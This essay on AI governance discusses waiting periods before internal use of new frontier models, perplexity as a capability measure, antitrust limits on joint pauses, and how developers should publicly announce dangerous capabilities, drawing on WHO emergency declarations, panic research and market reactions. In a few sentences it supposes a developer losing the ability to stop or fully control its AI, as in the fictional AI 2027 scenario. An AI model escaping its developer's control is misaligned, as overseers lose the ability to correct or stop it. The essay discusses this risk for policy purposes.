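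The effect accumulates over several generations of models. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. These figures depend on one group's assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself. But the delay is short because the older AI model is only slightly worse than the new one, and that would hold under many other assumptions.

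Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

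Other critics doubt that any domestic wait would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

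Amodei still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that it's possible to build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous the next few systems will be. If the risk is moderate and testers mainly need time to find faults, 60 days is useful and even 14 is better than nothing. If nobody will know how to control superintelligence for many years, neither wait makes much difference. Even for finding faults, 14 days seems short, since Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to check one attack on a cipher.

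### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That's a fair worry if the companies can raise the limits whenever they reach them. A limit that moves only after an outsider has approved the safeguards would be a real constraint, but according to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI's proposal nor an earlier essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, provides for outside checks.

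Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a shared metric on 22 November. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which it calls the loss, on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

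A developer can calculate the measure before the later stages of training and anticipate a jump. The score changes smoothly, whereas a model may suddenly pass a test of hacking skills. The measure also doesn't require anyone to define AGI.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with the company's own figures and two objections. The first was that each developer tests on its own private code, so a result of 0.8 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.8 at another. The second was that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pre-training. Kaplan gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. Kaplan also warned that if developers agreed to cap only pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs,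 and that this might be more dangerous.

An independent tester could fairly easily make scores comparable by keeping one secret set of code and running every company's models on it. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is a more serious problem, because the two models have the same perplexity but clearly different abilities. Perplexity could still serve as an early warning, but whether a developer has to stop would depend on tests of particular dangerous abilities.

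### Why agreeing may be illegal

OpenAI has also asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. But competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, which normally treats an agreement to restrict output much like an agreement to fix prices. In September 2026 an antitrust suit targeted an alleged pact among the developers. Executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily agreed to anything, but the suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its safety staff from discussing a joint pause with a rival.

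American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied in effect that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry couldn't overrule that choice because it thought competition itself was harmful.

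Developers have safer options. A company can make a promise on its own, as Anthropic did with the 14 days, and let rivals decide whether to copy it. It can also join rivals in asking for a law or regulation, since American courts generally protect companies that jointly petition the government. And it can ask the Justice Department in advance whether the department would challenge a particular agreement. A law would be the strongest option because it would bind every developer. Amodei wants such a law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and doesn't think complying with it should shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

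### What would make a rival match the pause

A company's statement that it is waiting gives rivals little reason to slow down. In the racing model, a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and a runner-up that slowed down in response to a false promise would fall further behind. The announcement therefore has to describe something outsiders can check.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed design. The developer sends an auditor a hash of each version of the model it wants to use, and its staff may use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule covers any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, such as when another model is already causing damage, the auditor can let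 the developer use one named version early to deal with that incident alone.

This is stricter than Anthropic's promise, which bans the new model only from capability research. Under Anthropic's rule, an engineer could presumably use the model on the first day to write a tool for the sales department, and a colleague might adapt the tool to run experiments. The model could also write data that is later used to train its successor. A ban on nearly all internal use is much easier to audit than one that depends on what each engineer intended.

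For a rival to trust a pause and match it, the announcement should contain at least:

- the hash of the paused version, and the date on which an auditor received it
- the uses the developer has banned, including writing training data for later models, and the uses it still allows
- the length of the wait, and the test results that would extend it
- the names of the evaluators, with confirmation that they can see the usage logs and publish any breach
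- the conditions under which the developer would end the pause early, such as clear evidence that a rival has continued

The announcement doesn't need to include the training method, the model's weaknesses or even a precise capability score. Rivals need to know that the pause is real, and most of the information that shows this doesn't help anyone build the same system.

The exit condition, the last item on the list, is the most delicate. A developer that pauses without one may lose its lead to a less careful company, while a vague condition lets it resume whenever it likes. A developer could promise a short wait whatever happens and a longer one if the law requires the same of its competitors. Anthropic's position is close to this, with 14 days now and 60 to 90 proposed for everyone. A direct offer to wait 60 days if OpenAI does too would be clearer, but it would also be closer to an agreement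 that could raise antitrust concerns.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and a private promise gives them even less reason to wait. Amodei's essay notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials could use the hotline to tell each other that a pause had begun, but each side would still need a way to verify it, and neither is likely to let the other's evaluators read its developers' usage logs.

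## Making the public announcement: who speaks and how people react

Most people outside the industry will hear of a capability jump through news reports, and whether they believe it will depend partly on who announced it. The developer knows the most about its model but also sells it. According to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), Americans dislike AI companies and their leaders and think they have too much influence on politicians. They want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it, so a developer can't fix its credibility problem just by having a politician make the announcement.

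### Five possible announcers

The table compares the main candidates. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Announcer | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The best available | Severe | Hours | Low for claims that help sales, higher for admissions that hurt them |
| The developer, with an outside panel's statement on the same day | Nearly as good, if the panel has tested the model | Smaller, if the panel writes its own text | Days to weeks | Probably the highest for technical claims |
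| A government | Whatever the developer has shared, plus intelligence | May want to use the capability, or to help or punish a company | Hours to weeks | Good for protective advice, but varies with people's politics |
| An international body | Very little at present | The least tied to one company or country | Weeks or months | Untested |
| An employee acting without permission | Detailed but narrow | May have a grievance, but usually risks a career | Minutes | Depends on the documents |

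A developer speaking alone is most believable when the news hurts its own interests. When OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold, it was also pausing some of its own work. Even then, readers can't tell how much of the announcement is a warning and how much is a sales pitch.

An outside panel helps with this. The cryptographers' review group, for example, published its own assessment on the same evening as Anthropic's lattice papers. The panel has to publish on its own site, in words the developer hasn't approved, and its members should answer journalists' questions themselves. If the news can't wait for a full review, the panel can list what it has and hasn't checked. Such a list is less reassuring than an endorsement, but it makes people more likely to believe the panel next time.

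Governments are better placed than AI companies to tell people what to do. A hospital manager who ignores an AI company's blog post will probably follow an instruction from the health department. But officials are less convincing about the capability itself if they won't explain it. After the NSA's warning of 2 December 2026, outsiders had to guess what the companies had found. President Clinton responded well in August 1996, when NASA announced possible fossils in a Martian meteorite. He said what the discovery would mean if scientists confirmed it and promised further study. Most scientists now doubt that the meteorite contains fossils, but Clinton didn't have to correct his statement.

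No international body could do the job today. The United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel's task is to write annual assessments, and it has no right to examine an unreleased model. Castro's clearing house would have had the same problem, because developers would have chosen what to send it.

An employee is the last resort for announcing a breakthrough, when the developer hides something and the official channels fail. The risk is that one person can be sincerely wrong. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told The Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Few researchers agreed with him. Google replied that its reviewers had found no evidence for his claim, and dismissed him the following month. Lemoine had published an edited conversation, but outsiders couldn't question the model themselves. An employee with test records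 that others can interpret is in a much stronger position, especially if a government institute already has a copy.

For most findings, the developer and an outside panel should therefore speak on the same day, and a government should add protective advice if people need to act. The developer would still decide whether there is something to announce.

### How WHO declares an emergency

Under international health rules, a state must report a possible emergency to WHO, but WHO's Director-General, not the state, decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The Director-General normally consults an advisory committee of outside experts, who hear from the affected countries and disclose any conflicts of interest.

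The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to consider whether to declare the new coronavirus an international emergency (WHO, 2020). China had reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. The virus was passing from person to person, and by an early estimate each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others. Members disagreed on the first day, met again after Wuhan announced new containment measures, and still disagreed. Several thought it was too early for a declaration because of its "restrictive and binary nature". The committee offered to meet again in about ten days and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

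The committee met after seven days instead. By 30 January China had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost 14 times as many as a week earlier, and 170 people had died. Another 18 countries had 83 cases between them. The committee now agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and the Director-General declared one that day, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020).

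The committee's advice doesn't bind the Director-General. In July 2022, nine members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, but the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. The experts could disagree in public without blocking a decision, and it was clear who had made it. AI developers often leave this unclear, for example by announcing a finding "after consulting outside experts" without saying whether the experts agreed.

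Lawyers have criticised the declaration mainly for being all or nothing. Pavone (2022), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic, the Failure of the Binary PHEIC Declaration System*, called for reforms that would encourage states to report and respond earlier. During the mpox outbreak, Gian Luca Burci, a professor of international law, told Devex that the binary system was an obstacle to assessing events that "don't necessarily check all the boxes". An intermediate alert would let countries prepare in proportion to the risk. It might also make them more willing to share information, because they would have less reason to fear the travel bans that can follow a full declaration, according to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?*

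*Problems with traffic light approaches to public health emergencies of international concern* (Wenham, 2021) disagrees that more levels of alarm would help, arguing that states refuse to follow expert advice when it conflicts with their short-term interests. The events of early 2020 support this to some extent, because many governments did little in the month after the emergency declaration. But an earlier, milder alert might have given health officials in those governments something to cite when arguing for action, so the two views are easier to reconcile than the debate suggests.

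The amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for especially widespread and disruptive outbreaks of infectious disease. The critics had wanted a lower level, but member states rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency, so the Director-General still can't issue one.

WHO used the new rules on 17 May 2026, when its *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) declared an emergency but specified that it was not a pandemic emergency. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and two in Uganda, but there were 246 suspected cases, and eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. The Director-General didn't wait for the committee, which met two days later. WHO (2026) issued the committee's recommendations on 22 May.

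A quick declaration didn't stop the outbreak. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November. Nobody can know how much worse a slower start would have been. Helen Clark, co-chair of an independent panel on pandemics, thinks that any declaration comes too late for many people and that governments should spend more on prevention. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the panel's finding that mpox had circulated for more than 50 years before WHO first declared it an emergency.

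An AI version could include the lower level of alarm that health officials lack. The lowest level might mean that a developer has a serious finding and outsiders are checking it, the next that the outsiders have confirmed it, and the highest that people need to act now. Wenham's objection is a reason to attach a duty to each level. The lowest, for instance, would oblige the developer to postpone any wider release of the model. Within one country, the head of a government testing institute could decide which level applies, but would need a legal right to publish without a minister's approval.

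### Do people panic?

Officials have long worried that alarming news would cause panic. In 1953, a US government panel on flying saucers warned of mass hysteria. In a more recent poll, a quarter of Americans expected people to panic if scientists discovered alien life.

Researchers who study disasters have found little evidence that people panic in emergencies. They distinguish fear, which is common and often useful, from panic, in which people flee or fight for safety with no regard for others. After the London bombings of July 2005, the psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. Selfish behaviour was rare and helping was much more common, although many people had thought they might die. Survivors may prefer to remember helping, and those who died can't give an account, so the London figures may slightly understate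 selfish behaviour. In the World Trade Center in 2001, more than 99% of the people below the floors that the aircraft hit got out, according to the US government's investigation. Sociologists had been reaching similar conclusions about fires, floods and explosions since the 1950s.

The usual counterexample is Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938 in the form of news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Newspapers reported terror across the country. The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril later estimated that six million people had heard the play. In a poll taken about six weeks afterwards, 28% of listeners said they had taken it for real news, and 70% of those said it had frightened or disturbed them. Together, these figures imply that it frightened or disturbed about 1.2 million people (6 million × 0.28 × 0.7).

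The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow re-examined this evidence in 2013 and concluded that the panic was largely a myth. A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only 2% were listening to the play. By the time of the poll, people had read weeks of coverage about the supposed panic, which may have altered their memories. "Frightened or disturbed" also covers much milder reactions than running into the street. Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate, because radio was taking their advertising. Some listeners were terrified, and Cantril's team interviewed many of them, but they were a small minority of a fairly small audience.

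Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018), in *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, studied reactions to milder news, the discovery of alien microbes. They used software to measure the share of words expressing positive or negative feelings. In one study, about 500 Americans imagined the announcement and described how they would react. Positive words made up 5.1% of their answers and negative words 1.3%. When they described how humanity would react, the shares were 3.8% and 3.0%. People evidently expect others to take the news worse than they would themselves, which may be why officials worry so much about panic.

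In a second study, 256 people read a real newspaper article from 1996 about the Martian meteorite, and 249 others read one about scientists creating a synthetic cell. Both groups reacted positively, but the readers of the synthetic cell article used about four times as many negative words (2.0% against 0.5%) and words about risk (1.05% against 0.26%). The synthetic cell is the better comparison for AI because people made it and may misuse it.

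One result seems to contradict the others. Participants in the first study rated how far they agreed that they would worry about risks and be excited about rewards, and the paper concludes that they saw more risk than reward. But on the scale it describes, 1 meant strong agreement and 7 strong disagreement. The averages were 4.0 for risks and 2.5 for rewards, so participants agreed more strongly that they would be excited about rewards. Either the paper describes the scale wrongly or this result is consistent with the others.

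Neither kind of evidence applies fully to AI. Kwon and colleagues recruited Americans online, told them about harmless microbes and measured what they wrote within a few minutes. Drury and colleagues studied people who could see the danger and knew where the exit was, but someone who hears that a model can break into banks has no obvious way to escape the danger.

Americans would also start out more negative than the readers of the meteorite story. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults in late June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys and found the same balance in all of them. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that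 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. It also found that people worried much more about other people using AI to do harm, the kind of danger a cyber capability creates.

But concern has not turned into panic. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) covers surveys going back to 2021. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The June 2026 survey came after the announcement of Mythos and the shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models, yet the share was only two points higher than a year before, close to the margin of error. Many of the people who said they were worried also asked chatbots about their health and budgets.

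People seem to want somebody to take charge of AI. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of people in a poll by the AP-NORC research centre thought so. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. An announcement that explains who is dealing with the problem would address that wish more directly than a promise that there is nothing to fear.

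Views of AI's risks also differ by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If a politician makes the announcement, some people will judge it by the politician's party, which is another reason to have scientists speak first. All these polls are American, and people elsewhere may react differently.

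A rush can be dangerous when each person gains by moving before the others. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise money. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. Many were calm, well-informed companies that didn't want to be the last to withdraw. News that an AI model can empty bank accounts might set off a similar run, so banks and their regulators would need to hear the news before the public does and have statements ready.

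### Markets

Investors react within minutes, but sometimes to later publicity rather than the announcement itself. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors realised that DeepSeek might be able to train a competitive model with far fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered at the time. Yet DeepSeek had released its R1 model a week earlier, and the training cost that alarmed people, about $5.6 million, came from a December report on an earlier model. The main change over the weekend before the fall was that DeepSeek got more attention, as its app reached the top of Apple's download chart in the United States.

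Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% on the Tuesday but were still about 10% below Friday's price. Part of the fall may have come from a misreading of DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it without that caveat. A developer should put the most important caveat in the same sentence as the number, since people will quote the sentence alone.

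Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several similar security companies fell on 27 March 2026, the day after Fortune reported on Anthropic's leaked draft about Mythos. Investors apparently feared that a model this good at finding flaws would reduce demand for security products. They had learned about the threat from the leak, but not about Anthropic's plan for addressing it. Anthropic's official announcement on 7 April covered both, and named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners in the plan, Project Glasswing.

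Research on ordinary software flaws also suggests that having a remedy ready helps. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal studied 147 announcements of flaws from 1999 to 2004. The software maker's shares fell about 0.6% on average, and more if there was no patch yet.

Developers can give investors some time to read the announcement before they trade by publishing after the New York market closes. The main session runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so an announcement at 4:30 p.m. leaves 17 hours before the next one. This pause is only partial, because Tokyo opens that evening, New York time, some American shares trade overnight, and cryptocurrencies, which a cryptographic finding could affect most, never stop trading. Late Friday would give investors the longest break, but defenders would have to work through the weekend. An afternoon early in the week is a reasonable compromise. If attackers could use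 the news at once, however, the developer should publish when most defenders are at work, even if investors get less time to read.

During an embargo, people who know the secret can profit from it, and even an innocent share sale looks bad once the news is out. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, sold shares and options worth about $39 million in November 2017, five months after Google told Intel about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws and before the public knew. Intel said the sale was unrelated and followed a plan arranged in advance, but Krzanich had adopted that plan only in October.

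Insiders can also trade in other companies' shares. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned in 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy his company and within minutes bought options in a similar company, Incyte. In April 2024 a California jury found him liable for insider trading. An AI researcher who knows about an unannounced model could similarly trade shares in a rival developer, a chip maker or a security firm. Glasswing's partners had early access to Mythos, so some people at the security companies whose shares fell in March may have known about it before investors did.

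An embargo agreement should therefore ban trading in every company the news might affect, as well as bets in prediction markets. The developer can draw up the list of companies with a lawyer and freeze its own executives' planned share sales. US rules generally stop listed companies from giving important news to selected investors, but allow them to tell people who have promised to keep it confidential. The written agreement therefore protects the developer too.

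### What the first statement should contain

WHO (2005) published guidelines for announcing outbreaks after reviewing research on risk communication and consulting experts in Singapore. The guidelines are over 20 years old and summarise the evidence without setting out individual studies, but their main points fit the later cases well. Panic is rare, and rarest when officials have been candid. Bad news seems more frightening the longer officials withhold it, especially if somebody else reveals it. Officials shouldn't wait just because there are few cases or little information, and they must speak if people could reduce the risk by changing their behaviour.

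For an AI developer, this advice leads to a first statement that covers:

- what the model did, how often it succeeded and under what conditions
- who checked the result, and what they have not checked yet
- what nobody knows, including whether other models can do the same
- what people should do, with separate advice for defenders and the public
- when the next update will come

A statement about the hospital example might read as follows, with invented details:

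"Our unreleased model can break into some hospital networks without human help. It succeeded in 11 of 40 tests on copies of real networks. A government institute repeated 10 of those tests and is publishing its own findings today. We don't know whether other companies' models can do this. We have seen no attacks of this kind, but we might not have noticed them. Hospitals should install the updates listed below and call our support line if they need help. Patients should keep their appointments. We are not publishing the method, because attackers could copy it. We will publish an update at noon on Thursday, even if we have learned nothing new."

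Company lawyers may object most to the sentence about attacks the developer might not have noticed. But WHO warns against excessive reassurance, and a company that says there is no danger will lose people's trust if an attack follows. The sentence about the method also matters because, in WHO's experience, people usually accept that officials are holding something back if they admit it and give a good reason.

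The advice to patients is needed because people who read that hackers can enter hospital networks will wonder whether to go to hospital, and some may cancel treatment they need. WHO recommends telling people what they can do because it gives them some control and helps them respond more sensibly. If there is nothing useful for them to do, the developer should say so.

The Ebola statement of May 2026 is a good example. It gave the case numbers, acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the true number of infections, and explained why the outbreak was probably much larger than the count. It gave separate advice to the two affected countries, their neighbours and all other countries, which it told not to close their borders. An AI developer could likewise give separate advice to software maintainers, hospitals and patients.

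WHO also advises letting well-known critics watch decisions being made, and even take part, because people then don't need to trust the officials as much. A developer could invite one of its sharper critics to join the outside panel. It should also choose its spokesperson beforehand. A researcher who can explain the tests will probably do better than a chief executive, who will face questions about the share price.

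### Telling the public early

The best-known case for early disclosure is an October 2024 article in TIME by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, who disagreed about much else in AI policy. They proposed that the public should hear when a leading developer first observes a major new capability, even if the model is still in development. Developers would also publish their arguments that their models are safe and the goals they train the models to follow, and the law would protect employees who reported problems.

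Their main reason was that outsiders can't debate or prepare for something they don't know about. If a company uses its best models only internally, the public may be judging AI by systems that are many months out of date. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, describes where this could lead. In it, the public learns from a leaked memo that the leading company has a dangerous model it can't fully control. The story isn't evidence, but the draft about Mythos did leak less than a year after it was published.

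In an essay that same April, Kokotajlo also argued that if a company develops very advanced AI in secret, only a small group of insiders can check its claim that the system is safe, and they work under pressure and tend to agree with each other. Publication would let far more scientists look for mistakes. This reasoning is persuasive for publishing safety arguments and test results, but much less so for attack code or training methods, which the proposal doesn't require anyone to publish.

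The obvious objection to making developers announce every major capability is that it gives them a regular excuse for hype, and rivals may hurry to match each one. False alarms can also do harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States and found more casualties in places where more of the recent warnings had been false. A typical increase in the false alarm rate (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. People who hear every few weeks that a new model is dangerous may similarly stop listening.

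These are good reasons to control how the announcement is made, but weaker reasons for silence. Developers could fill in the same form every month, say, whether or not anything had happened. The form would have no room for product names, prices or launch dates, and would require developers to report how many attempts had failed. Most reports would be dull, which would help journalists learn to tell a routine one from a serious one, and a missing report would be newsworthy. A finding that met the trigger would still need its own announcement within the 30 days suggested earlier, or sooner if people could act to protect themselves.

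Early disclosure is hardest to defend for automated AI research, because the public can't install a patch as it could for a software flaw, and rivals may learn the most from the news. But citizens can ask their representatives for a law if they hear about the research early enough for the law to matter. The decision affects everyone, so it is hard to justify leaving it to a few hundred employees and officials.

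### Correcting a mistake

A developer that speaks early will sometimes be wrong. WHO had to correct its Ebola declaration on the day it came out. The first version included a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, a city of many millions, but a second test was negative. WHO changed the text and added a note giving the old sentence, the new one and the date, so anyone who had read the first version could see what had changed. Kevin Weil's deletion of the post about the Erdős problems was worse, because people who had seen the claim had to find the correction somewhere else.

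People may keep relying on a false claim even after a clear correction. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction also gave them another cause, such as arson. A developer that withdraws a claim should therefore explain what produced the result, for example that the model had seen the answers in training. If it doesn't know yet, it should give a date for reporting its findings.

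The wording of the original announcement also affects how much damage a mistake does. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that particles called neutrinos seemed to travel slightly faster than light, arriving 60 nanoseconds too early. The physicists had spent months looking for an error, and they presented the result as an anomaly for others to examine. The following February they found a badly connected optical cable. Two of the experiment's leaders resigned after colleagues lost confidence in them, but the team had much less to retract because it had never claimed to have disproved Einstein's theory of relativity.

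An AI developer should send the correction to everyone who received the original announcement, including the officials and defenders it warned privately. If the outside panel supported the claim, it should publish a correction too. Hospitals that disconnected equipment need to know quickly that they can reconnect it. If possible, the person who announced the discovery should also announce the correction, because fewer people will listen to a company's next warning if its chief executive presented the discovery on television but the retraction appeared only in a footnote.
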